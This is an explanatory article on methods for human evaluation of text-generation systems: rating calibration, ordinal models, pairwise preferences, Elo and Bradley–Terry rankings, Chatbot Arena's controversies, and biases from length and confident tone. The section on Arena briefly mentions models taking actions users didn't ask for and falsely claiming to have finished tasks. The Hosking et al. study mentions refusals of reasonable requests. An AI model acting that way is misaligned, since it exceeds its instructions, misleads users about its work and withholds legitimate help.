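Evaluators score identical texts very differently. In *Calibration and context in human evaluation of machine translation*, Knowles and Lo (2024) analysed WMT 2022 data in which all the annotators for a language pair scored the same 100 segments, in the same order and with the same context. One English–Japanese annotator never went below 52, while most of the others gave some scores under 25. Another placed 98 of the 100 scores near three of the slider's tick marks, effectively using the continuous scale as roughly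 a three-point one. The most extreme annotator gave every segment a score between 83 and 87.

### Why standardising the scores may not help

Researchers often try to remove such differences with z-scores. They subtract the evaluator's own mean μ from each score x and divide by the evaluator's standard deviation σ, which measures how widely the scores are spread:

z = (x − μ) / σ

If two people score the same texts and one is simply ten points stricter, their z-scores will match. But the formula can also remove real differences between texts. Knowles (2021), in *On the Stability of System Rankings at WMT*, illustrates this with three small batches, each containing a translation that scored 50:

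| Raw scores in the batch | z-score of a 50 |
|---|---:|
| 0, 25, 50, 75 | 0.39 |
| 25, 50, 50, 75 | 0.00 |
| 25, 50, 75, 100 | −0.39 |

If the first batch comes from a harsh annotator and the third from a lenient one, the adjustment is correct. But the annotators may be equally strict, and the first may have received a terrible translation and the third an excellent one. In that case, the formula gives the 50 in the first batch a higher adjusted score only because that batch also contained a terrible translation.

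This became a practical problem at WMT when annotators began to judge whole documents, because a batch no longer contained every system. Knowles reran the rankings with real data and found that including a very good or very bad system could change the order of the others.

Z-scores also preserve the shape of each person's scores. An evaluator who mostly uses the two ends of the scale still does so after standardising, and unequal steps remain unequal. Standardising can also magnify noise. The annotator who stayed between 83 and 87 had a standard deviation of about 0.8, so one point on the slider, which may be only six pixels wide, becomes about 1.3 standard deviations. For an annotator with a standard deviation of 25, the same change in z-score would take more than 30 points.

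A better approach is to have everyone score a shared calibration set and to calculate each person's mean and standard deviation from that set alone. Differences between the means then can't come from differences in the texts. The calibration set takes up a larger share of the work when each person scores fewer other segments. In the data from Knowles and Lo, the 100 shared segments were under 3% of the work for the median English–Chinese annotator, who scored 3,600 others, but 11% for the median English–Japanese annotator, who scored only 800 others.

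### Asking about the system instead of the text

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky propose avoiding averages of text ratings. In their method, system-level probabilistic assessment (SPA), an evaluator reads several texts from each of two systems, X and Y, and estimates how likely it is, from 0% to 100%, that X is the better writer. The evaluator decides how to weigh a dull text against a disastrous one. The researchers then average the evaluators' estimates and test whether the result differs from 50%.

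They tested SPA on stories by four GPT-3 models, which from smallest to largest are ada, babbage, curie and davinci. They also included a story written by a person for each prompt. They recruited 100 crowdworkers and kept 90. Each worker read 25 stories, one from each of the five sources for each of five prompts, without being told which source was human. The workers then gave five SPA estimates and rated one story from each source from 1 to 5.

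Ethayarajh and Jurafsky expected five results: each of the three larger GPT-3 models would beat the next smaller one, people would prefer the human writer to ada, and they would have no preference between the human writer and davinci.

| Comparison | Expected result | SPA: chance that the first is better | Ratings: first minus second |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| ada – human | Human better | 42.0%* | −0.82*** |
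| babbage – ada | babbage better | 68.8%*** | +0.64*** |
| curie – babbage | curie better | 63.0%*** | +0.32 |
| davinci – curie | davinci better | 57.5%*** | +0.24 |
| human – davinci | No preference | 54.4% | −0.39* |

One star marks significance at the 10% level and three stars at the 1% level, after correcting for multiple comparisons. SPA produced all five expected results. The ratings produced two and also put davinci significantly ahead of the human writer. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky conclude that the ratings had distorted people's preferences.

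### How strong is the evidence from the stories?

The experiment counts as a success for SPA only if the expected results are right. For the three comparisons between GPT-3 models, the expectation is based on earlier evidence that larger models write more coherent and creative text. That is plausible, although the davinci model also had a different version number from the other three, so size may not have been the only difference. The larger model also had the higher mean rating in all three comparisons, so the two methods give the same ranking and differ only in how certain the result is.

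That could be because an SPA estimate drew on five stories by each writer, while a rating covered only one. A single story is a noisy sample of a writer's work, so ratings of all five would have given more precise means. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky regard the comparison as fair because they had the same number of answers for each method, but each SPA estimate contained more information than a rating.

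They reject noise as an explanation because they calculate that every test had a power close to 1, even at a significance level of 0.1%. This can't be right for the two differences that were not significant. They calculated power for differences of the size they had observed, and if a test were almost certain to detect a difference of 0.32 points, the observed difference of 0.32 would have been significant.

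The expectation about davinci and the human writer is weaker because it rests on an earlier finding that people could not tell davinci's text from human text. People may be unable to identify the author and still prefer one story. The researchers had also cut the human stories so that none was longer than the longest machine story for its prompt. Some may have lost their endings, so readers may have had good reason to prefer davinci's.

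The results also depend on the significance level. At the usual 5%, SPA would no longer show a significant preference for the human writer over ada, and the ratings would no longer show one for davinci over the human writer. SPA would then give four expected results and the ratings three, instead of five and two. The experiment shows that SPA can work, but it's weak evidence that ratings distort preferences.

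SPA also has limitations. It doesn't measure how much better one system is than another, and each new opinion requires another person to read several texts from every system. In a later experiment with images, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky excluded people whose two estimates, for X beating Y and for Y beating X, added up to more than 110%. After this and other checks, 29 of 60 people remained. Evaluators may also differ in how they use percentages, as they do with ratings. Given the same evidence, a cautious person may answer 60% and a confident one 95%.

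SPA is most attractive when evaluators want to know which system people would choose overall, and when those people can read enough output to decide. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky recommend showing them at least four outputs per system. In the image experiment, people who had seen only one output from each system were surprisingly sure of their answers.

### Ordinal regression

Researchers can also keep the ratings and analyse them differently. Ordinal regression assumes that the evaluator has a continuous impression of quality, which cutpoints divide into ratings. She answers 1 if her impression falls below the lowest cutpoint, 2 if it falls between the first two, and so on. The cutpoints don't have to be evenly spaced.

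The model can estimate cutpoints from how often people use each rating. Syiem and Velloso explain this with a standard normal distribution, a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If 10% of ratings are 1s, the first cutpoint is at −1.28, because 10% of the distribution lies below that value. If another 15% are 2s, the second is at −0.67, with 25% of the distribution below it.

The invented example below continues from there. Both systems use system B's cutpoints, but system A's average quality is 0.3 higher on the hidden scale.

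| Rating | B's ratings | Upper cutpoint | A's ratings |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 10% | −1.28 | 6% |
| 2 | 15% | −0.67 | 11% |
| 3 | 25% | 0.00 | 22% |
| 4 | 30% | 0.84 | 32% |
| 5 | 20% | none | 29% |

Real software instead starts from the ratings of both systems and estimates the cutpoints and the difference of 0.3 together.

A mixed-effects model also allows for differences between evaluators and between items. In an ordinal mixed-effects model, the probability of a rating no higher than k is:

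P(rating ≤ k) = Φ(τₖ − system − evaluator − item)

Φ is the share of the bell curve below a value, and τₖ is the upper cutpoint for rating k. The other terms raise or lower the hidden quality. A strict evaluator has a negative term, which makes low ratings more likely for every system. The model can also let the difference between systems vary between evaluators, since some people may particularly like A.

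Linear mixed-effects models, which are still common, make similar adjustments but treat the ratings as interval data. *PRISM-X* (2026) uses one to analyse 16 scores from each participant, on a scale from 0 to 100, with a separate baseline for each person. *Blinded Multi-Rater Comparative Evaluation of a Large Language Model and Clinician-Authored Responses* (2026) uses them for clinicians' ratings of answers about diabetes.

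Howcroft and Rieser (2021), in *What happens if you treat ordinal ratings as interval data?*, used simulations like those of Card and colleagues to compare the power of the two kinds of model. They took cutpoints and amounts of variation from several real sets of ratings, then simulated 100 comparisons of two systems for each combination of settings.

The ordinal model was more likely to find the difference in every setting, especially when the difference was small or the ratings varied a lot. With 50 items per system, it had about as much power as the linear model with 100. Of 12 differences between systems estimated from real data, nine were smaller than three-quarters of the average distance between cutpoints. With 100 items and three ratings per text, a study needed the ordinal model to reach 80% power for a difference of that size, unless the ratings varied unusually little. The sample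 sizes that Card and colleagues calculated with linear models may therefore be too small for researchers who use those models on ordinal ratings.

The size of the advantage is less certain. Howcroft and Rieser generated the artificial ratings with an ordinal model, so the ordinal analysis's assumptions matched the data exactly. They also corrected the linear model's significance tests for small samples, but took the ordinal model's results directly from a software package. If those results are too lenient in small studies, the ordinal analysis made some of its extra detections only because it counts any difference as significant more easily. Ordinal regression is a sensible default, but this simulation isn't enough to justify halving a study's sample.

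The basic model also assumes that evaluators share the same cutpoints and differ only in how strict they are overall. An evaluator who never uses the middle of the scale violates that assumption.

### When the ratings overlap

Neither ordinal regression nor a rank test solves the problem of comparing X, which got two 3s, with Y, which got a 2 and a 5. Ordinal regression estimates cutpoints from how often people use each rating, so it can't show that a particular evaluator values the five points at 0, 4, 7, 8 and 9. A rank test compares each of X's texts with each of Y's. X wins half the time, so the result is a draw, even though the mean favours Y and the evaluator's values favour X.

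*Ordinal data, metadata, and models* (2021) objects to the usual advice to use ordinal methods, arguing that they don't really assume less. When one set of ratings has both more bad texts and more excellent ones than another, ranking the two sets requires deciding how many excellent texts make up for a bad one. A statistical method that ranks them anyway has made that decision without any information about what the ratings are worth.

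We don't need to make this decision if one system has at least as large a share of ratings at or above every point of the scale, a pattern called stochastic dominance. In the example above, A has a larger share than B of ratings of 2 or more (94% against 90%), 3 or more (83% against 75%), 4 or more (61% against 50%) and 5 (29% against 20%). A's average will therefore be at least as high as B's whatever values we give the points, as long as a higher rating is never worth less. With values of 0, 4, 7, 8 and 9, for example, A averages 7.15 and B 6.55.

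Schnuerch, Haaf and colleagues (2022), in *Meaningful Comparisons With Ordinal-Scale Items*, recommend checking for dominance before comparing averages. In one of their invented examples, 100 Marines and 100 students report how often they feel sad. The students have the higher mean, but more Marines than students answer "never" (40 against 5) and more also answer "always" (30 against 20), so neither group is simply sadder. In real data, small violations of dominance can arise by chance, so they provide a statistical method for comparing four possibilities: no difference, a constant shift, dominance without a constant shift, and a more complicated pattern.

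### When a plain mean does little harm

A plain mean will usually put two systems in the right order if one dominates the other, the same people rated both, and few ratings are at the ends of the scale. The last condition matters because, on a five-point scale, a system whose quality varies a lot loses marks for its worst texts but can't score above 5 for its best, so it may have a lower mean than a steadier system of equal average quality. Liddell and Kruschke, in *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models*, warn that treating ratings as interval data gives no sure way to detect such errors. A researcher has to run an ordinal model as well and compare the results.

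Recent studies that analysed ratings with both averages and ordinal models mostly reached the same conclusions either way. In *Are Caption Metrics Broken?* (2026), people rated captions that varied in source and delay. The ratings were not very skewed and seldom reached the ends of the scale. Source and delay had significant effects in both a linear and an ordinal model. In *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (2025), an evaluation of AI counselling, ordinal models gave results in the same direction as the original scores. Researchers may be more likely to publish such a check when it agrees with their main analysis, but these cases show that averaging is often harmless.

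Adding up the answers to several questions about the same criterion, as in a true Likert scale, also makes a mean easier to defend. Amidei and colleagues argue that evaluators are more likely to interpret the steps consistently when they see all the questions together with the same labels. But of the 37 papers they reviewed that used a Likert scale, only one used it this way, and some statisticians reject the argument even for scales used this way.

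A team can report how many texts received each rating, whichever statistical model it uses. This takes one line per system and lets readers check for dominance, apply their own values or count the failures. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) reports a similar summary for a study in which people rated how well labels fitted a set of concepts. Labels from an automatic pipeline got a 4 or 5 in 79% of cases, compared with 63% for labels written by people. In an ordinal model, the estimated odds of a higher rating were 2.38 times as high for the pipeline's labels (95% interval 1.23 to 4.01). In a linear model, their ratings were an estimated 0.47 points higher. The percentages are the easiest to understand, and they don't depend on equal steps between the rating points.

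## Running a preference test: from choices to a ranking

Suppose a team runs a preference test on systems A and B with one pair of summaries for each of 200 articles. Both summaries in a pair must summarize the same article, or the choice may depend on which story was more interesting.

The team hides which system wrote each summary and removes any clues, such as a product name. It also randomizes which summary in each pair goes on the left, because some people favour whatever they read first. If A were always on the left, that habit would look like a preference for A. The wording of the question matters as much as it does for ratings. In the swimming pool example, people might choose B when asked "Which summary reads more smoothly?" but A when asked "Which summary would you rather rely on?"

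Suppose that A wins 120 of the 200 comparisons. Its win rate w is 60%, and an approximate 95% confidence interval for n comparisons is:

w ± 1.96 × √(w(1 − w)/n) = 0.60 ± 0.07

The true win rate is therefore probably between 53% and 67%. This formula assumes the choices are independent, so if three people judge each article, the team can resample articles instead. It draws 200 articles at random, allowing repeats, computes the win rate from all the judgments on them, and repeats this several thousand times. The middle 95% of these win rates is the interval.

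### Are preferences better than ratings?

Saying which of two texts is clearer seems easier than deciding whether one text deserves a 3 or a 4. Belz and Kow (2010), in *Comparing Rating Scales and Preference Judgements in Language Evaluation*, tested this by using both methods to evaluate the same texts. One set was introductions to Wikipedia articles in which systems had chosen how to refer to people. The other sets were the weather forecasts and image descriptions from their study of sliders.

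In the preference version, evaluators saw two texts with a slider between them and moved the pointer towards the better one, further if they preferred it strongly. In the table, each arrow goes from ratings to preferences. Agreement is again measured by Kendall's W.

| Texts and criterion | Judgments | Significant differences between systems | Agreement |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Wikipedia, clarity | 300 → 300 | 19 → 26 of 45 | 0.54 → 0.72 |
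| Wikipedia, fluency | 300 → 300 | 27 → 24 of 45 | 0.76 → 0.73 |
| Forecasts, clarity | 484 → 1,210 | 24 → 34 of 55 | 0.50 → 0.63 |
| Forecasts, readability | 484 → 1,210 | 23 → 32 of 55 | 0.53 → 0.54 |
| Images, adequacy | 896 → 3,136 | 7 → 19 of 28 | 0.47 → 0.57 |
| Images, fluency | 896 → 3,136 | 15 → 22 of 28 | 0.68 → 0.65 |

Preferences revealed more differences in five of the six rows. They also removed most of the effect of who was judging, because an evaluator's strictness can't make one text in a pair look worse than the other. Ratings of image adequacy varied more between evaluators than between systems, while preferences differed between evaluators no more than expected by chance.

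The numbers of significant differences overstate the advantage of preference tests, because Belz and Kow collected more preferences than ratings (2.5 times as many for the forecasts and 3.5 times as many for the images), and a larger study finds more differences with either method. The extra data may also have raised agreement. Each person who rated forecasts saw two texts from each system, while each person who compared them saw every system ten times, which makes that person's average opinion of a system more stable.

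Only the Wikipedia experiment had equal numbers. In it, preferences were clearly better for clarity and slightly worse for fluency. Evaluators' consistency with themselves on clarity also rose from 0.53 to 0.69. Belz and Kow think the fluency result may be partly because evaluators compared each system only with the original article. The study is good evidence that comparison helps people apply a criterion they find difficult, but it doesn't show that comparison helps with every criterion. It also doesn't test a bare choice between two texts, because evaluators gave the strength of each preference.

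Van der Lee and colleagues cite several studies in which rankings were more consistent than ratings and less sensitive to the order of the texts, though they note that most such studies used a single rating question. Translation researchers have tried both methods on a large scale. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky describe a 2007 study in which annotators took longer and agreed less when they rated translations than when they ranked them. WMT ranked systems by comparison until 2016, when it tried scores from 0 to 100. The two methods put the systems in a very similar order, so with enough judgments either can produce much the same ranking. WMT switched to scores the next year because they also indicate how good a translation is.

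### Turning choices into scores

With more than two systems, a plain average of win rates can mislead, because a system that met only weak opponents will have a high one. The usual solution is a model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each system i a strength βᵢ, and the probability that i beats j depends only on the difference between their strengths:

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(βᵢ − βⱼ))

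A computer finds the strengths that make the observed choices most probable. Rearranging the formula gives the difference for any win rate p:

βᵢ − βⱼ = ln(p / (1 − p))

The right-hand side is the log-odds. For a win rate of 60%, it is ln(0.6/0.4) = ln 1.5, or about 0.41. Many leaderboards convert this to the scale of Elo ratings, which come from chess:

Elo difference = 400 × log₁₀(p / (1 − p))

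A 60% win rate corresponds to a rating difference of 400 × log₁₀ 1.5, or about 70 points. For the 120 wins out of 200, the interval from 53% to 67% becomes roughly 20 to 120 points. Only differences between ratings are meaningful, so a leaderboard's average can be any number, such as 1,000 or 1,500.

The model can also predict the result of a comparison that nobody has made. If A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time, A's lead over C is 0.81 in log-odds, or 141 Elo points. The model therefore predicts that A will beat C in 69% of comparisons.

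The original Elo method updates ratings after every comparison instead of fitting them all at once. In a common version, a system gains 32 × (s − E) points, where s is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and E is the win probability implied by the current ratings. If two systems both have 1,500 points, E is 0.5, so the winner rises to 1,516 and the loser falls to 1,484. The final ratings depend on the order of the comparisons, which makes sense for chess players who improve over time but not for fixed systems, so a Bradley–Terry fit is usually the better choice for them.

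### Comparing many systems

Comparing all 45 pairs of ten systems (10 × 9 / 2) on 200 articles would take 9,000 judgments. The Bradley–Terry model lets evaluators skip some pairs, as long as a chain of comparisons connects every system to every other.

Adaptive pairing chooses the next comparison from the results so far. If A has won nearly all of its first 50 comparisons with J, another would add little information, so the software pairs systems whose order is still in doubt or that have few comparisons. Van der Lee and colleagues recommend the TrueSkill algorithm for this kind of study. It tracks each system's estimated strength and the uncertainty of that estimate, and it can rank many systems with far fewer judgments than comparing every pair would require.

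In best–worst scaling, evaluators pick the best and worst text in a set, which gives more information per screen than comparing two texts. If an evaluator sees four summaries and picks A as best and D as worst, researchers learn that she prefers A to B, C and D, and prefers B and C to D. Her two choices settle five of the six pairs, all except B and C.

With ten systems, nine well-chosen sets of four are enough to show every pair on the same screen at least once. The evaluator reads 36 summaries and makes 18 choices, instead of reading 90 and making 45, though some pairs will remain unsettled. The five results from a screen are not independent, since misreading one summary can affect three of them. The method also suits short texts better than long ones, because it is hard to keep four reports in mind.

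### What to do with ties

Forcing evaluators to choose can reveal a slight preference, but when an evaluator has no preference, her answer is noise. If researchers allow ties, they have to decide how to count them, and that decision can change which system ranks first.

Suppose that evaluators compare systems P and Q with the same baseline, 100 times each:

| | Wins | Losses | Ties | Win rate without ties | Ties as half a win | Ties as no win |
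|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| P | 30 | 20 | 50 | 60% | 55% | 30% |
| Q | 52 | 38 | 10 | 58% | 57% | 52% |

System P has a higher win rate against the baseline than system Q if the researchers drop ties, but Q's is higher if they count each tie as half a win. Both calculations are valid. Dropping ties shows which system people choose when they have a preference, but it hides the fact that half the time they had no preference between P and the baseline. Reporting wins, losses and ties separately takes no extra work and lets readers do either calculation.

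Ties also move ratings closer together. Under the Elo rule above, a system with 1,600 points should beat one with 1,500 in 64% of comparisons. If a tie counts as half a win, a tie between them moves about 4.5 points from the higher-rated system to the lower-rated one.

### What a choice leaves out

A preference test counts a win the same whether the preferred text is slightly better or much better. Suppose we could measure the quality of each text from 0 to 10. System X beats system Y 6 to 5 on 60% of articles and loses 0 to 5 on the other 40%. X has a win rate of 60% and leads by 70 Elo points, but its average quality is 0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 0 = 3.6, while Y's is 5. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky make the same objection to comparisons of single texts, since people may prefer the system that loses more often if the other one sometimes fails catastrophically.

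Conversely, a large gap in ratings can come from a tiny difference in quality, because it shows only that people agree about which text is better. If two systems write identical summaries except that one always omits the final full stop, careful readers might choose the other 95% of the time, giving it a lead of more than 500 Elo points. Asking evaluators how strong their preference is, as Belz and Kow did, recovers some information about the size of the difference, but it brings back the problem that evaluators use scales differently.

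A text can also win without being good, so it makes sense to ask after each choice whether the winner is good enough to publish. Including human-written texts in the comparison helps too, if those texts are good.

Finally, a group's preferences can go round in a circle, even when each person's are perfectly consistent. Suppose three evaluators rank three systems:

| Evaluator | Best | Middle | Worst |
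|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Evaluators 1 and 3 prefer A to B, evaluators 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and evaluators 2 and 3 prefer C to A. Each system beats one of the others by two votes to one and loses to the other by the same margin. The Bradley–Terry model can't represent this cycle, because it scores all systems on a single scale. With equal numbers of comparisons it gives A, B and C the same strength and predicts a 50% win rate for every pair, although the true rates are 67% and 33%.

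If some pairs are compared more often than others, the choice of pairs can decide the ranking. Suppose most evaluators prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Without any comparisons between A and C, the model ranks A first and C last. This could matter if, for example, some readers want short answers and others want detail. A table of win rates for every pair would show the cycle, but a single column of ratings does not.

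### A ranking from nine evaluators

In *Hacking Generative Perplexity*, Franca and Tong (2026) ran a small preference test on text from thirteen sources: twelve trained language models and real web text. Most of the models were diffusion models, which refine a whole passage in repeated steps instead of writing it one word at a time. In each comparison, one of nine evaluators saw the first 35 words of two anonymous passages and chose the more fluent, natural and coherent one, or skipped the pair. The evaluators made 304 comparisons, and the researchers flagged and removed four of them.

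Thirteen sources make 78 pairs, so the remaining 300 comparisons average fewer than four per pair. Each source appeared in 41 to 49 of them. A model called ELF-M had the highest Elo rating, at 1,628 points, followed by Plaid at 1,594 and the real text at 1,555. The lowest-rated model had 1,349.

ELF-M led the real text by 73 Elo points, but chance could easily produce a lead of that size, so it does not necessarily mean that people had come to prefer machine text. With about 45 comparisons against evenly matched opponents, a source's win rate has a standard error of 0.5/√45, or 7.5 percentage points, which is equivalent to about 50 Elo points. The standard error of the difference between two sources is about 70 points. The gap of 279 points between the top and bottom models is much harder to explain by chance. Franca and Tong sensibly advise reading the ratings as broad tiers.

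The short extracts may also have favoured the models, because a model may write a good opening and then become incoherent, which nobody can notice in 35 words. When Franca and Tong had four LLM judges compare full passages of 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words), all four ranked the real text first. Ratings from one judge, Nemotron, correlated fairly well with the human ratings (0.67), but this is only a rough check on the judge because it read more text than the people did.

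The judges also show how much ties can matter. They could answer "both good" or "both bad", and either answer counted as half a win for each side, whereas a pair skipped by a person did not affect the ratings. One judge, MiniMax-M3, called a tie in 93% of comparisons, nearly always because it considered both passages bad. Its ratings for the machine texts shown in the main results ran only from 1,469 to 1,532, and it ranked a program that strings together random common words third out of 21 sources. Nemotron called a tie in 22% of comparisons, and its ratings for the same machine texts ran from 679 to 2,026. MiniMax-M3 may have been right that most of the passages were bad, but counting "both bad" as an ordinary tie discarded that information.

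### A ranking by public vote

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, applies the same idea to millions of votes. It began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. A visitor types any request, two anonymous models reply, and the visitor votes for one of them or for a tie. The site then reveals the models' names. According to Arena, only votes cast before the reveal count towards the rankings, and the site picks a new pair of models after every vote.

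Unlike in an ordinary study, visitors bring their own questions, so the items keep changing and a developer can't prepare answers to a fixed list. But nobody selects the voters or checks whether they can judge the answers, and the results describe the preferences of people who choose to visit. Answers can also win votes by being longer or more attractively formatted, as discussed in the next section.

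The site first used Elo ratings and later switched to the Bradley–Terry model. LMArena's *Arena-Rank* presents the code behind the leaderboard, with sample results from about 140,000 votes released in July 2025. Gemini 2.5 Pro came first with 1,124 points (95% interval 1,118 to 1,131), and the tenth model had 1,061. By the Elo formula, that 63-point gap means voters would choose the first model over the tenth only 59% of the time. The models in fourth to seventh place were within five points of each other, well inside the margin of error, so a fall from fourth to seventh would mean very little.

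### The dispute over private testing

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, accused the leaderboard of favouring large companies. They analysed data on 2 million votes and 243 models, and found that some companies could test many unreleased versions of a model under code names and publish only the score of the version they chose to release. Meta tested 27 versions shortly before it released Llama 4. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, an AI company with its own models on the leaderboard.

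Choosing the highest of several scores inflates the result, even if all the versions of a model are equally good. If a company tests ten identical versions and each score has a standard error of 10 points, the highest score will be about 15 points above the true value on average. Singh and colleagues submitted the same model twice under different names and got scores of 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models in between. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between. In a simulation, the best of 20 versions scored about 50 points higher than a single submission.

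Arena replied that the scores of 1,052 and 1,069 were consistent, since each had a margin of error of about 20 points. That is correct, but it doesn't answer the criticism, because a company that can discard the lower score benefits from this noise. Arena also objected that the researchers had chosen an arbitrary amount of variation for their simulation. Arena estimated that 50 tests with 3,000 votes each would raise a score by only about 11 points, and that the effect would disappear as visitors cast new votes.

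The two sides' figures measure different things. A rough calculation suggests that with 3,000 votes per version, luck alone would raise the top score among 50 identical versions by about 14 points, which is close to Arena's figure. In the simulation by Singh and colleagues, the versions also differ in how much voters like them. The advantage from those differences is real, and new votes won't remove it. Arena considers this a good thing because the site helps companies find their best model.

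Whether private testing is a good thing depends on what the ranking is for. It does little harm if readers want to know which released model Arena's voters like best, once enough new votes are in. There is more reason to worry if they want to know which company builds better models, since a company that tries 27 versions on these voters is more likely to find one they like than a company that tries only one. Arena said that every company may test as many versions as the site has room for, and that its policy had been public since March 2024. LMSYS (2024), the research group that then ran the site, had indeed announced "preview testing" with model providers. The programmer Simon Willison was disappointed that Arena's first response skipped over the problem of companies discarding their lower scores.

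Singh and colleagues also criticised the distribution of votes. On some days a single model from Google or OpenAI took part in up to 34% of all comparisons, while the highest share for the small company Reka was 3.3%. Companies can train on the requests that visitors send to their models. In an experiment, training on Arena data raised a model's win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena pointed out that ArenaHard uses only 500 fixed questions and an LLM judge, so the result doesn't show how much a model would gain with real voters.

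The two sides also disagreed about how much of the data went to open models, mostly because they used "open" differently. Arena quoted the critics' figure as 8.8% and said the correct one was 40.9%. In the paper, fully open-source models received 8.9% of the data, and models whose weights anyone can download received another 29.7%. The total of 38.6% is close to Arena's figure.

The complaint about retired models is that their ratings may go out of date. Singh and colleagues counted 205 models that the site had almost stopped showing to visitors, although it officially listed only 47 as retired. A retired model keeps a rating based on its old opponents and the requests people made at the time. If either has since changed, its rating may no longer be comparable with those of newer models, just as a missing comparison between A and C can distort the ranking in the three-evaluator example.

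### Arena in 2026

Arena has since adopted some of the critics' proposals. In *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, its policy as of April 2026, Arena promises a public list of retired models. If a company tested a model anonymously before release, Arena marks the model's score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. It also reweights votes to correct for showing some models more often than others. However, Arena doesn't say in the policy that it discards the votes from before release. If it keeps them and collects an equal number of new votes, about half of any advantage the model gained by luck will remain.

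Companies may still test several versions and receive the results privately. Singh and colleagues had called on Arena to limit the number of versions, for example to three at a time, and to publish every score. Arena has released its ranking code and part of its data, so outsiders can check how it turns votes into ratings, but they still can't see the scores of versions a company decided not to release.

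The project has become a large business. Constantin (2026) reported in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* that its paid evaluation service had reached $100 million in annualised revenue. In October Arena raised $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion, according to *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家. Arena describes itself as a neutral third party, yet it sells evaluations to the kind of companies it ranks. This makes the unpublished scores harder to defend, although it doesn't make the rankings biased.

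Arena has also added a ranking for alignment, which covers whether a model takes actions the user didn't ask for, attributes statements to the wrong source, or falsely claims to have finished a task. A visitor choosing between two polished answers could easily miss these problems.

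## What sways a preference: length, confidence and style

A reader who votes for the longer of two answers may want the extra detail or may assume that a long answer is a thorough one, and the vote is the same either way. In the second case, length is a confounder, a property that affects how readers judge a different quality, here thoroughness. A confident tone, technical vocabulary and formatting such as bullet points can have the same effect.

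Researchers can look for confounders by measuring many properties of each text and checking which ones correlate with high scores. But good texts differ from bad ones in many ways, so this rarely shows which property mattered. A more convincing test is to change one property, keep the rest as similar as possible, and see whether the judgments change.

### What an overall score leaves out

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, did both. In their first experiment, crowdworkers judged 900 news summaries, product descriptions and answers to how-to questions. Four language models had written most of them, and the rest were reference texts. One group gave each text an overall score from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important. A second group looked for ten types of error, such as false statements, repetition, and refusals of reasonable requests.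 Using separate groups meant that the list of errors could not influence the overall scores.

The researchers then used a regression to estimate how much each type of error lowered the overall score. Refusals lowered it most. False statements and misrepresentations of the source text lowered it much less. Four types had no measurable effect, but each occurred in fewer than 1% of the texts.

People may give factual errors little weight because they don't mind them or because they don't notice them, and the regression can't be used to distinguish the two. It may also understate the effect of factual errors, because crowdworkers agreed less about them than about refusals (0.64 against 0.94, corrected for chance), and inconsistent marks make any relationship look weaker.

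The experiment also included texts that a model had written for a different request. The error group correctly marked these as irrelevant. They also marked them as factually wrong more often, even though their instructions were to judge the facts regardless of the request. This looks like the halo effect found in rating tasks.

### Errors in confident text

For the second experiment, Hosking and colleagues generated 1,500 texts, either with a hidden instruction to answer cautiously, authoritatively, in simple language or in complex language, or with no hidden instruction. Separate groups again gave overall scores and marked errors, while a third group rated how assertive and how complex each text was. The researchers checked 300 texts for each type of error themselves to estimate the true error rates. The table leaves out refusals.

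| Instructed tone | Factual errors, according to crowdworkers | Factual errors, according to the researchers |
|---|---:|---:|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The assertive texts were the least accurate by the researchers' count, but a team relying on the crowdworkers would have judged them the most accurate. Crowdworkers reported factual errors about half as often as the researchers did in cautious texts, but only about a tenth as often in assertive ones. The pattern was similar for misrepresentations of the source. Complex language made no clear difference to how many factual errors the crowdworkers reported.

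The crowdworkers were told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, but they probably did little checking. The task paid £0.60 per pair of texts and the median pay came to more than £13 an hour, so a typical worker spent less than three minutes on each pair.

The researchers' own figures are rough, because they knew what they were testing and because each percentage comes from only about 60 texts, if they spread their 300 checks evenly over the five kinds of instruction. At that sample size, the difference between 12.5% and 24.6% could be due to chance, but the gap between 2.2% and 24.6% is much too large for that.

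Overall scores were higher for texts that people considered more assertive (a correlation of 0.68) or more complex (0.53). A model may sound surer when it has a better answer, so these correlations alone don't show that an assertive tone raises scores. Instructing models to write cautiously or assertively provides somewhat better evidence. The cautious texts got the lowest scores, and the assertive ones scored slightly higher than texts written with no such instruction. But the cautious instruction also raised the share of refusals from 3.5% to 24%, so the lower scores may not be due to tone alone.

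All of these were scores from 1 to 5, although evaluators saw two texts at a time, so the results are relevant to both ratings and pairwise choices.

### Reversing the lengths

*JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested how length affects experts' judgements. Fifty-one practising lawyers, with a median of 10 years' experience, judged answers to 30 realistic legal tasks, such as drafting counterarguments to a brief. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the answers at three levels, following instructions to make them excellent, good or intermediate in six respects, including precision and completeness.

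Each lawyer chose between pairs of answers on some tasks and scored individual answers on others. For scoring, they used a rubric, a list of criteria worth a set number of points, which legal experts had written for that task. The lawyers chose the answer from the higher level in 66.9% of comparisons, while the rubric scores put it ahead in only 54.2%, counting ties as half. A choice took a median of 1.9 minutes, compared with 4.7 for a rubric score. The researchers tested LLM judges separately.

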